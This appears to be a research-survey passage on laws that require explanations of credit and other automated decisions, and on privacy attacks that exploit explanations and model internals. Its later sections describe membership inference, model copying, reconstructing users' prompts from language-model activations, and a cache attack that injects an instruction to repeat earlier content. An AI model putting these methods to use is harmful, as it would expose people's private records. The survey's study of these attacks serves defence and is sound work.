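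Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access to information when disclosure would endanger such a secret, but the EU's Court of Justice found this blanket exclusion incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims a secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. It lets the authority or court check whether the explanation is true, which the applicant usually cannot do.

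The revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) goes further for many consumer loans. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. Article 18 covers credit assessments that involve automated processing, even when an employee approves the result. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, give their own point of view, and have a person review the decision. The directive does not cover loans secured by a mortgage.

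Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on high-risk systems, which include most systems that score people's credit or screen job applicants. If such a decision significantly and adversely affects someone, they can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add more for job applicants than for borrowers.

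Article 86 falls under the Act's general start date, which was 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind back to as late as December 2027. Those duties are in a different chapter from Article 86, but that chapter also contains the rules that define a high-risk system. A company might therefore argue that the right to an explanation has no practical effect until those rules apply.

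### American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit and in some other cases. The notice must state the principal reasons specifically and accurately, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026). Under the CFPB's credit regulation, lenders cannot merely tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score. In Sexton's *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (2026), the compliance lawyer Peter Idziak says that lenders also can't just give the AI's decision as the reason.

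When a model has many inputs, the lender must pick out the principal reasons. The CFPB's official commentary accepts two methods, comparing the applicant input by input either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. The two methods can give different answers. If those who narrowly passed average $50,000 in income and $14,000 in debt, the applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $15,000 loses 10 points on income and 2 on debt by the first method. If all applicants average $42,000 in income and $10,000 in debt, the same applicant loses 2 points on income and 10 on debt by the second. The notice would list low income first under one method and high debt first under the other, and the lender may lawfully send either version.

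The choice of baseline causes the same problem for feature attributions, which many lenders with opaque models use to fill in these notices. FinRegLab therefore recommends that lenders test whether an explanation method is reliable in the setting where they use it.

CFPB circulars from 2022 and 2023 warned that lenders must give specific reasons however complex their model is, and must not simply tick the closest item on the sample form. The agency can easily revoke such guidance, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. Whatever the circulars' status, the statute and the regulation still require specific reasons. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) still advised mortgage lenders in July 2026 to record how they turn a model's outputs into reasons, so that fair-lending reviewers can check them.

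Lenders must still explain refusals, but federal agencies have retreated from checking whether lenders treat groups equally. The CFPB removed the effects test from its credit regulation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, postponed all its fair-lending examinations until after January 2026, according to Cooley's *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams*. It also stopped looking for disparate impact, to comply with a presidential order. FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight* welcomes this change as freeing banks from defending themselves against flawed statistics. Banks may still run their own tests. Bank Director's *AI executive order raise new questions for fair lending compliance* notes that a bank that stops testing risks its reputation, and that examiners under a later president could review what it did.

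In November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), its first framework for examining banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence" in line with another presidential order. The framework is written for the agency's examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it sets no new requirements for banks, but Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) observes that banks usually follow such guidance closely. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework. Explainability is one of many factors that a bank could consider when classifying a system's risk. The framework acknowledges that opaque systems may make outcomes harder to explain, and says that using AI does not change a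 bank's legal obligations.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) also reports the group's complaint that the framework leaves out the responsibility of boards and senior managers. That complaint seems overstated, since Morrison Foerster's summary mentions both, though only to say what they "may" do. The group's fair lending point is stronger. Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Refused applicants are already entitled to reasons, so the audits would be the more important change.

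The Federal Reserve warned in the same month that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that an applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. If a company sold the lender a report on the applicant's rent payments, the lender must name that company, and the applicant can ask it for a free copy and dispute any errors. If the lender read the payments from bank statements the applicant supplied, there may be no such company to contact.

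*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) summarises the requirements that take effect on January 1, 2027. Banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and provide a way to correct mistakes. A full list of data could expose a wrong entry or an unexpected input that a short list of principal reasons would omit. To judge whether an item mattered, the customer would still need to know how the model used it.

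### True reasons for unequal treatment

Under all of these laws, a refused person is unlikely to discover discrimination from their own explanation. Suppose the lender starts using the postcode index from the earlier example, on which group A averages 0.8 and group B 0.2. It adds 20 times the index to each score and raises the pass mark to 30. It selects its reasons by comparing refused applicants with those who narrowly passed, who average $51,000 in income, $15,000 in debt and 0.5 on the index. The table shows two applicants it refuses.

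| | Applicant from group A | Applicant from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $35,000 | $40,000 |
| Debt | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Postcode index | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Score | 11 | 4 |
| Effect of income | −16 | −11 |
| Effect of debt | −10 | −10 |
| Effect of postcode | +6 | −6 |
| Income needed for approval | $54,000 | $66,000 |

If the lender gives two principal reasons, both applicants learn that their income was too low and their debts too high. Both statements are true, and each applicant would have been approved with a high enough income. But with the same debts, the applicant from group B needs to earn $12,000 more to be approved. Someone with an income of $60,000 and debts of $20,000 would score 36 in the first area and get the loan, but would score 24 in the second and be refused. The refusal notice would correctly give debt as the reason.

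If the notice had given a third reason, the applicant from group B would have seen that postcode was a factor and might have suspected discrimination. But identifying discrimination requires comparing applicants, and a single notice does not show how the lender treats other people. The lender could also defend the use of postcode as a good predictor of repayment, and the applicant would have no data to dispute this.

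Counterfactual explanations would be more revealing than lists of reasons if people could pool them. A campaign group that collected many refusals would notice if people with equal debts needed very different incomes to be approved, and could then look at where they lived. Vredenburgh suggests a similar role for free advocates, who could gather complaints from many people like Kyle Behm and look for a pattern. Few applicants will pool their explanations on their own, and the group would see only those who came forward. Comparing outcomes across all of a lender's applicants is a much more direct test for bias.

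According to Vredenburgh, American discrimination law deals with this difficulty by starting from statistics. If an employer hires one group at a much lower rate than others, it must justify its practice, so nobody has to infer a motive from a single rejection. In lending, such statistics now count for less because the federal government has retreated from disparate impact. Applicants still receive individual reasons, but these reveal little about discrimination.

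### Challenging a decision

A person who contests a refusal has to show that the lender broke a rule or got a fact wrong. A technical explanation is poorly suited to showing that the lender broke a rule. The applicant might learn from it that income lowered the score by 11 points, but not whether the law permits the lender to use income in that way or whether the model predicts equally well for the applicant's group. Vredenburgh argues that accountability requires stating the relevant rule and the reasons for it, which neither an attribution nor a counterfactual contains.

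*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines how far technical explanations can satisfy the AI Act. Its example is a system that predicts how much longer patients will need intensive care, to help hospital coordinators decide whom to move when beds run out. Most of the Act's duties fall on the company that supplies the system and the hospital that uses it. The supplier must make the system clear enough for the hospital to interpret, and the hospital must assign trained people to oversee it and tell patients when it has been used in decisions about them.

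An explanation designed for these duties goes to the coordinator, who wants to know whether to trust a predicted length of stay. A patient moved out too early would have different questions, such as whether the prediction used the right test results and what priority rule the hospital applied. Hummel and colleagues conclude that explanation methods can help organisations comply with the Act but cannot fulfil its obligations alone, since compliance also requires technical standards, risk management and legal assessment. They also urge designers to consider the relationship between the people who use a system and the people it affects, which the Act leaves largely implicit. They analyse legal duties rather than actual disputes, so they do not measure how often explanations help claimants.

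Explanations are better suited to correcting factual errors. An applicant is often the best person to notice that their file lists a debt they have paid off or an employer they never worked for. To spot such errors, they need to know which data the lender used, but not how the model works. The Austrian customer could challenge her refusal because it did not fit her good score, and Australians could challenge their debt notices because they knew when they had worked. Corrections also benefit the lender, which might otherwise turn away reliable borrowers because of clerical mistakes.

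Even a correct objection to a refusal is useless unless someone has to consider it. Vredenburgh accepts that a person whose benefits an agency has stopped cannot use an explanation to overturn the decision without an appeals process. The Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to human review as well as an explanation. American lenders must give reasons in an adverse action notice, but the notice requirement does not oblige them to reconsider.

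## How explanations leak personal data

Laws that require lenders and hospitals to explain their decisions protect the people those decisions affect, but the explanations can put at risk the privacy of people whose past records trained the model. They can make it easier to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. An attacker must already hold much of the record to test this, but a match can reveal something the attacker didn't know. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that recommends treatments for a particular disease and is trained only on people who have it. An employer who knew an applicant's age, weight and blood pressure could learn the diagnosis by confirming that a clinic had used the applicant's record to train such a model.

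### How certainty gives people away

Training pushes a model's outputs for its training records towards certainty, so models are often more certain about those records than about new ones. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models*, exploited this through gradient explanations, a type of feature attribution that measures how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. When an output is close to certain, small changes in the inputs make little difference to it, so the attributions for training records are close to zero and vary less from one input to the next.

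The attacker needs only the variance of the numbers within one explanation. If an explanation consists of attributions *φ*₁ to *φ*ₙ with average *m*, the rule is to classify the person as a member of the training data when

(1/*n*) Σ (*φ*ⱼ − *m*)² ≤ *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold.

Suppose a clinic's logistic regression has three inputs with weights of 4, −2 and 1. Each input's gradient attribution is its weight times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the patient's predicted probability. A patient from the training data with a probability of 0.9 gets attributions of 0.36, −0.18 and 0.09, which have a variance of about 0.05. A new patient with a probability of 0.6 gets 0.96, −0.48 and 0.24, with a variance of about 0.35. A variance threshold of 0.1 separates the two, but it would misclassify a new patient whose case was easy to predict or a training patient whose case was hard.

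In this example the variance depends only on *p*, so an attacker who could see the probability would learn nothing more from the explanation. Shokri and colleagues similarly found that, in neural networks, having both the probabilities and the gradients gave no significant advantage over having just one of them. The explanation helps an attacker most when a service otherwise returns only a decision, as lenders usually do.

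The attack also depends on the size of the attributions. When the researchers rescaled all explanations to the same overall size, the attack did no better than guessing. A refusal notice that lists reasons without numbers should therefore reveal very little to this kind of attack.

In the main experiments, random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The table compares the results of an attacker with access to gradients with that baseline.

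| Dataset | Inputs | Categories to predict | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100 | Above 50%, and close to the strongest attack tested |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 100 | Above 50%, but weaker than an attack using probabilities |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 100 | Weak |
| Hospital (diabetic patients' readmissions) | 127 | 2 | About 50%, unless the attacker also knew the true outcome |
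| Adult (incomes from a US census) | 24 | 2 | About 50% |

The attack became more accurate as overfitting increased. A model overfits when it learns details of its training records that do not apply to new ones, and researchers measure overfitting by the gap between the model's accuracy on training records and its accuracy on new ones. Shokri and colleagues deliberately trained models with gaps of up to 25 percentage points. The Adult model hardly overfitted, which helps explain why the attack failed on it.

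Experiments on artificial datasets, each with 10,000 training records, varied the number of inputs from 1 to 10,000. With up to about 100 inputs, the size of the gradients had almost no correlation with whether a record was in the training data. A correlation appeared between roughly 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. With that many inputs, records lie far apart, and a model can fit each one individually instead of learning a general pattern. The pneumonia model had 46 inputs and the New York mortgage models had seven, so this attack would probably fail against them. Models trained on medical images or genetic data have thousands of inputs and could be much more exposed.

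LIME seemed safe in these tests. Shokri and colleagues suspected that this was because LIME relies on altered copies of a record that look unlike real records, so the model's responses to them reveal little about its training. They suggested that this might be a defect. If a model has memorised people's records, a faithful explanation should reflect that, so faithfulness conflicts directly with privacy.

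### Showing training records as examples

Some methods explain a prediction by displaying the training records that influenced it most. The influence of a training record *x* on a case *y* is

*I*(*x*, *y*) = *L*(*y*, model trained without *x*) − *L*(*y*, model trained with *x*),

where *L* measures the model's error on *y*. The method displays the *k* records with the largest influence in either direction.

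A training record often has a large influence on the model's prediction for that same record. An attacker can therefore submit a person's details and check whether the explanation returns the same record. A match confirms that the person was in the training data, whereas a low variance leaves some doubt.

Shokri and colleagues tested this on logistic regressions trained on 2,000 records. When each explanation displayed five examples, 63 percent of the Hospital records and 21 percent of the Adult records appeared in their own explanations. With only one example, the figures were still 33 and 10 percent. The gradient attack had largely failed on both datasets, so a model that seems safe with one kind of explanation can expose many people with another. Logistic regression is a readable model, but that did not protect people whose records appeared in the explanations. As the training set grew,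 the share of records exposed this way fell slowly, but the number exposed rose.

An attacker can also recover records of people they know nothing about. A few unusual records tend to dominate the explanations, so random queries soon return the same ones. The researchers designed queries for which the records already found would have no influence. On a set of dog and fish photographs, each described by 2,048 numbers, they recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training records. They recovered only 4 to 5 percent of the Hospital and Adult records, because this method cannot find many more records than there are values describing each record. Using each recovered record as the next query worked better on such data and recovered up to a quarter of the training set.

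*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies and describes explanations that use examples as intuitive for users but liable to breach privacy when they reveal data points. This matters in medicine, where such explanations have produced more consistently positive results with doctors than heatmaps have. A hospital that shows its own doctors similar past cases may reveal little that they could not already look up. If it sold the model to other hospitals, the same feature would show its patients' records to people outside the hospital.

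### Greater exposure of minorities

Shokri and colleagues found that the examples often put unusual people at greater risk of having their records revealed. The table gives results for the Hospital data.

| Group | Share of records | Revealed with one example | Revealed with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| White | 75% | 32% | 62% |
| African American | 19% | 36% | 66% |
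| Hispanic | 2% | 40% | 61% |
| Asian American | 0.6% | 33% | 70% |
| Children under 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% |

The racial differences are mostly small, and some of the groups are tiny. A group that makes up 0.2 percent of a 2,000-record training set contains about four children. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random training sets, but they call the findings preliminary.

The gaps were larger in the Adult data, where five examples revealed 40 percent of Asian and Pacific Islander people's records, 21 percent of white people's and only 16 percent of Black people's. Black people's incomes were easier to predict because only 12 percent of them had high incomes, compared with 25 percent of everyone in the data. The risk therefore seems to depend on how poorly a record fits the model's general pattern. Records of people in small groups are more likely to fit poorly, but being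 in a minority does not always increase the risk.

Fairness and privacy conflict here because the people who might benefit most when a model is inspected can also lose the most privacy. A hospital could leave small groups' records out of its explanations, but patients in those groups would then receive explanations based on people less like them. Shokri and colleagues warn of the same choice between exposing minorities' data and giving minorities poor explanations. Training on more records from a small group might reduce both problems, but more of its members would have to hand over their data.

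### Membership from counterfactual explanations

The size of the change in a counterfactual explanation indicates how far the person's record is from the boundary between the two possible decisions. Training often pushes this boundary away from the training records, so these records tend to need larger changes to reverse the decision.

*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz et al., 2026) turns this into an attack that needs only one explanation per person. The attacker first requests explanations for a few dozen people whom they already know to be in or out of the training data. From these, the attacker learns which distance best separates members from non-members and whether members lie nearer or farther, which varies between models. A hospital that had contributed patient data to a shared model would already know some of the members.

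Hamdache and colleagues extended the idea to LIME, whose simple linear model also estimates the distance to the boundary. The table shows the attack's accuracy with LIME and with two ways of finding counterfactuals: Wachter and colleagues' method, and Growing Spheres, which searches at increasing distances from the record.

| Dataset | Inputs | LIME | Wachter and colleagues' method | Growing Spheres |
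|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 600 | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Location | 446 | 71% | 80% | 80% |
| Texas | 6,170 | 64% | 76% | 82% |
| Adult | 14 | near 50% | 49% | 49% |

LIME looked safe only because earlier attacks did not measure this distance. Shokri and colleagues had themselves cautioned that an explanation does not necessarily protect privacy just because one attack fails.

Even a failed search for a counterfactual can leak information. On the Texas data, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 96 percent of non-members but only 78 percent of members, whose records were often too far from the decision boundary. A lender that replied "we could find no change that would lead to approval" would give an attacker some evidence that the applicant's record was in the training data.

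The highest figures come from models that overfit their training data. When the researchers used a Purchase model that generalised better, the distances for members and non-members overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The attack failed on Adult for the same reason, although the counterfactual methods found a counterfactual for nearly everyone in that dataset.

### Inputs and protected attributes from attributions

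Attributions can also reveal facts about the person who receives the decision, whether or not that person was in the training data. In the linear model with the postcode index, anyone who knows an input's weight and average can work backwards from its contribution:

value = average + contribution / weight.

The applicant from group B had a postcode contribution of −0.9, so the index must be 0.5 − 0.9/3, or 0.2. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reports that Toma and Kikuchi proved that inputs can be recovered exactly in this way from a linear model's Shapley values. It also describes how Luo and colleagues attacked explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They submitted their own inputs to learn how inputs related to explanations, then estimated another person's inputs from that person's explanation. Removing that person's record from the training data would not have prevented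 this.

In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) tried to infer people's race and sex from attributions. Their attacker trains a second model to do this, using a separate set of people whose race and sex are known. The table compares the results for race, using Integrated Gradients, with those of an earlier attack that used only the model's predictions. The figures are F1 scores (1 is perfect), which combine the share of the attacker's positive guesses that are right with the share of the target group that the attacker finds.

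| Dataset | Race not an input: predictions | Race not an input: attributions | Race an input: predictions | Race an input: attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| COMPAS | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Law school | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Credit card | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Duddu and Boutet conclude that such attacks work better with attributions than with predictions. This is clearly true for the COMPAS data when race is an input, but attributions add very little when it is not. Guessing can also produce high F1 scores. An attacker who assigned everyone to a group that made up 70 percent of the data would score 0.82, higher than any of the credit-card results. The experiment confirms that a model's outputs can reveal race even when race is not an input, but it gives only weak evidence that explanations reveal more.

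A useful audit can depend on the same signal as an attack. The Equal Treatment Inspector also predicts people's group from their attributions. In the invented lender's case, the difference in postcode attributions that shows an auditor the bias would let an attacker infer an applicant's race. Blurring individual attributions to stop the attacker would also make the audit harder, unless the auditor had separate access.

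### Copying the model

Explanations also make it easier to copy a model. If a model is a weighted sum of its inputs, its gradient is the list of weights, so one gradient explanation reveals them all. Oksuz and colleagues report that Milli and colleagues copied a network for recognising handwritten digits to 95 percent accuracy with 10 gradient explanations, while an attacker who saw only the predicted digits needed 1,000 queries. For larger image networks, gradient explanations reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold.

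Counterfactuals help because they lie close to the boundary between decisions. The invented lender that considered only income and debt told an applicant that either an income of $50,000 with debts of $15,000 or an income of $40,000 with debts of $10,000 would have been enough. If the lender's score is income minus *k* times debt, both combinations must just reach the pass mark. In thousands of dollars, this means that

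50 − 15*k* = 40 − 10*k*,

so *k* is 2 and the pass mark is 20. Offering the applicant two useful alternatives has revealed the lender's entire rule.

Copying a real model takes more queries. Oksuz and colleagues report that Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals to build a copy that agreed with a census income model about 93 percent of the time after 1,000 queries. Supplying several varied counterfactuals made copying even easier. Later researchers used counterfactuals to recover decision trees and random forests exactly.

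Copying a model mainly threatens a company's trade secrets, but it can also put personal data at risk. An attacker can test the copy as often as they like to find out whether a person's data was used to train the original, without the company noticing. Hamdache and colleagues describe an earlier attack that did this, although making the copy took up to a million queries. A campaign group could also copy a lender's model to check it for discrimination, so a lender's objections to copying may not always be about its customers' privacy.

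### How realistic the attacks are

Most of these experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes the attacks look more dangerous than they often are. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in a clinic's training data. An attack that correctly classifies 95 percent of members and 95 percent of non-members would identify 95 members but also wrongly flag 495 other people, so only about one in six of those flagged would be a member. A positive result would be much more reliable if the attacker already knew that the person had visited the clinic in the year the data covers.

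Researchers increasingly measure how many training-set members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members. Shokri and colleagues' variance rule looks weak by this measure. When Huang and colleagues applied it to a model that classified photographs, it identified only 1.1 percent of members while wrongly flagging 1 percent of non-members, about what chance would produce. They then trained many comparison models with and without each target record and estimated which group's explanations the real explanation resembled more. This attack identified 12 percent of members at the same error rate, and 2.5 percent when it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of non-members.

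Huang and colleagues tested only image classifiers adapted from large pre-trained networks, so their figures may not apply to tables of loans or medical records. Oksuz and colleagues, summarizing work by Pawelczyk and colleagues, report that an attack using counterfactuals on home-equity loan data correctly identified 5.1 percent of members while misidentifying 1 percent of non-members as members. In several tests on census and diabetes data, the attack did little better than chance.

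The attacker also needs suitable access. A refused borrower usually receives one notice, without numbers, about their own application. They would have to apply in someone else's name to test whether that person was in the training data. More plausible attackers include a business that pays for access to a scoring service, a partner in a joint medical project, and an employee. Shokri and colleagues assumed that their attacker knew the model, its training procedure and the membership of some records, which an insider is much more likely to know than a member of the public.

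Oksuz and colleagues examined 25 studies of attacks and found that attackers could obtain explanations without asking the company. They can sometimes calculate their own from a model's predictions, or intercept a report meant for another customer. A company may also publish a readable approximation of its opaque model, and in one study such approximations revealed more about whose data was used in training than the original models did. Limiting queries would not protect against an intercepted report or an approximation that anyone can download.

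In these studies, the riskiest type of explanation depends on what the attacker wants. Influential examples are the most direct threat to people in the training data, since they can display whole records. Numerical attributions are more useful for recovering the inputs of the person who receives the explanation, while gradients and counterfactuals are more useful for copying a model. In Shokri and colleagues' tests of attribution methods, raw gradients revealed more than Integrated Gradients about whose records were in the training data. *DeepLeak* (Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) found that properties such as an explanation's sensitivity to small changes predicted leakage better than its type.

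It is also hard to tell how much of a leak comes from the explanation. The fairest test gives the same attacker the same resources, with and without the explanation. In one such comparison on brain recordings, adding counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 percent. Another attack used attributions to decide which parts of an image to alter, then measured how the model's confidence changed. It was very successful, but a version that chose the parts without any explanation also did much better than older attacks, so withholding explanations would have stopped only part of the leak.

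## Personal data in the internals of language models

Language models can hold personal data in both their weights and their activations, and an auditor looking for bias may want access to both. The weights, which are the numbers a developer sets during training, may store passages from the training data, such as a phone number. The activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt, represent what the user has typed. Access to the weights therefore mainly threatens the privacy of people who appear in the training data, while access to the activations threatens the privacy of users.

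### Recovering a prompt from activations

Activations are lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, so engineers often treat them as safe to share. Some services run a model's first few layers on the user's device and send only the activations to a server, so that the text never leaves the device.

This protects users much less than it seems, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write *r*(*s*) for the activations at the last token of a prompt *s*. For the standard design of language model, they proved that, with probability 1,

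*s* ≠ *s*′ implies *r*(*s*) ≠ *r*(*s*′).

Mathematicians call such a function injective. Different prompts always give different activations, so in principle the activations identify the whole prompt.

In the proof, the distance between *r*(*s*) and *r*(*s*′) is a function of the model's weights. Because the model consists of smooth operations, this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only for a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of falling in it. The researchers ruled out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Training starts from random weights, and the usual procedure does not move the weights into the thin set. The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, so the researchers also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical.

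Their algorithm, SIPIT, can recover the text one token at a time because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. An attacker who has already recovered "The patient has" can run the model with different next tokens until one, perhaps "asthma", reproduces the leaked activations at that position. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 10-token prompt takes at most 320,000 trials, while guessing the whole prompt at once could take 32,000¹⁰. SIPIT tries promising tokens first, and on Mistral 7B it needed about 60 trials per token.

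Other researchers have since recovered text by different methods. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also worked token by token in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted all the tokens at once until the resulting activations matched the observed ones. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried much longer prompts in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. In every test in the table, the attacker had the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer.

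| Study | Model | Text | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | All, exactly |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | All, exactly |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 Small, last layer | 200 prompts of 10 tokens | 97.5% of prompts, exactly |
| Fan and colleagues | Ten Qwen3 and Falcon models, fifth layer | Patients' conversations with doctors, 112 tokens on average | 92–99.9% of tokens |
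| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, middle layer | One medical prompt of 4,112 tokens | F1 score of 0.87 for matching tokens |

Errors in the recovered text may not protect the user much. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered content words almost perfectly, and most of their failures involved common function words. Dong and colleagues recovered none of their longest prompts exactly, but an attacker can learn a diagnosis without getting every word right.

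Deep layers are harder to decode in practice. Dong and colleagues exactly recovered 53 percent of short prompts from the second of Llama 2's 32 layers but only 4 percent from the last. The high success rate on GPT-2's last layer suggests that this drop is due more to their method than to lost information, although GPT-2 is a much smaller model.

An attacker can also recover text without access to the model's weights. Dong and colleagues consider a dishonest safety auditor who can run their own texts through a company's model and see the activations. The auditor uses these texts and their activations to train a second model that translates activations back into text. For prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the method reached an F1 score of 0.82. It works best when the auditor's texts resemble the users' prompts.

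### Sharing and logging activations

Suppose a hospital wants outside researchers to check a clinical model for racial bias. To protect patients, it withholds the discharge notes and sends only the model's activations. If anyone can download the model, the researchers could probably reconstruct most of each note. Removing names from a copy of the notes would not help, because the activations would still come from the originals.

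Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that organisations should apply the same data-protection rules to stored activations as to prompts. They contrast this with the 2024 argument by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. Even if that argument holds for weights, it does not cover activations, because a user's exact words can be recovered from them.

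The same applies to companies that log activations to monitor their models. *PRISM* (2026), which describes a method for recovering the instructions represented in a model's activations, recommends restricting access to such logs, keeping as little as possible and telling users about the monitoring where appropriate. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents monitoring software that stores summaries of activations instead of the full activations, and can remove the prompt's text from its alerts. Removing the text would do little for privacy if the software kept the full activations.

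Other records of a model's internal workings can also leak prompts. To save time, services often cache some of the numbers a model has computed for the earlier part of a conversation. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes attacks that reconstruct users' inputs from such a cache, including one that adds an instruction to repeat the previous content. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) outlines how to extend the injectivity proof to the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token, so a complete record of those probabilities could also identify the prompt.

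Sharing only the few active units that a sparse autoencoder produces may not protect privacy. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) found that most of the leakage, including people's identity, came from which units were active, and little came from their values. The study covered image models, so it is only a reason for caution about language models.

A single score, such as a monitor's estimate that a request is dangerous, contains far too little information to reconstruct a prompt. But a score can be sensitive if it estimates the user's race or income.

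### Inferring who the user is

Users reveal clues about themselves through their hobbies, worries and choice of words. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes an artificial test in which a user mentions going to the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model must fill in the user's gender in a biography. The researchers traced the answer to particular neurons, some of which responded to gender. *DAIQ* (2025) found that models also assigned demographic traits to people who asked neutral questions, at similar rates in six subject areas.

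Researchers usually look for such inferences inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a trait from the model's activations. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes identified users' race with 100 percent accuracy from their introductions, some of which stated their race outright. Chen and colleagues (2024) used probes on Llama 2 13B to predict users' age, gender, education and economic status, with 91 to 98 percent accuracy.

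*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) questions what the results of Chen and colleagues mean. A classifier that used only the words and letter patterns in the same conversations, without a language model, was about as accurate. The users in these conversations were role-played, and their wording revealed the traits. High accuracy therefore does not establish that the model had formed an internal representation of its user, though it may have.

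Probes did much worse in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026). For Gemma, their F1 scores averaged over groups were mostly below 0.3. A tool that displayed these guesses would often be wrong. Perhaps the conversations contained fewer obvious clues.

If the clues are in the wording, anyone with the transcript could make the same inference without looking inside the model. An interpretability tool adds to the harm when it turns scattered clues into a labelled record that someone can store and search. For example, a bank's assistant might help a customer budget while a dashboard records "low income, 83 percent" beside the account. The bank then holds a fact the customer chose not to disclose or, if the guess is wrong, a false record that the customer has never seen and that may affect how staff treat them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026)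 warns that such inferences become a practical means of profiling as chatbot companies introduce targeted advertising.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* cites an earlier argument that users have an ethical claim to see what a model assumes about them, since they may want to correct it. This supports showing the guess to the user, but not storing it or passing it to a lender. Reducing bias doesn't always require a record of such guesses. Karvonen and Marks edited the directions for race and gender in hiring models without needing to read or store a guess about any applicant.

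### Finding and removing memorised details

Interpretability can also protect privacy by helping developers find the parts of a model that reproduce personal details from its training data. According to *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), models memorise more as training progresses, although they also forget some examples. Retraining a model without the personal details would be the most reliable way to remove them, but it costs too much to repeat for every removal request.

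Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) developed a method that takes less computation in *PrivacyScalpel*. They fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma 2 2B on emails from the energy company Enron, then gave it 13,200 prompts asking for people's email addresses, such as "The email address of [NAME] is". The model gave the right address for 5.15 percent of the prompts, or about 680.

Their method has four steps:

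1. Train a probe at each layer to distinguish text that contains email addresses from text that does not, and choose the layer where the probe is most accurate. This was layer 9.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents on that layer's activations.
3. Run the model on 1,538 passages that contain email addresses, and rank the latents by how active they are from the start of the address.
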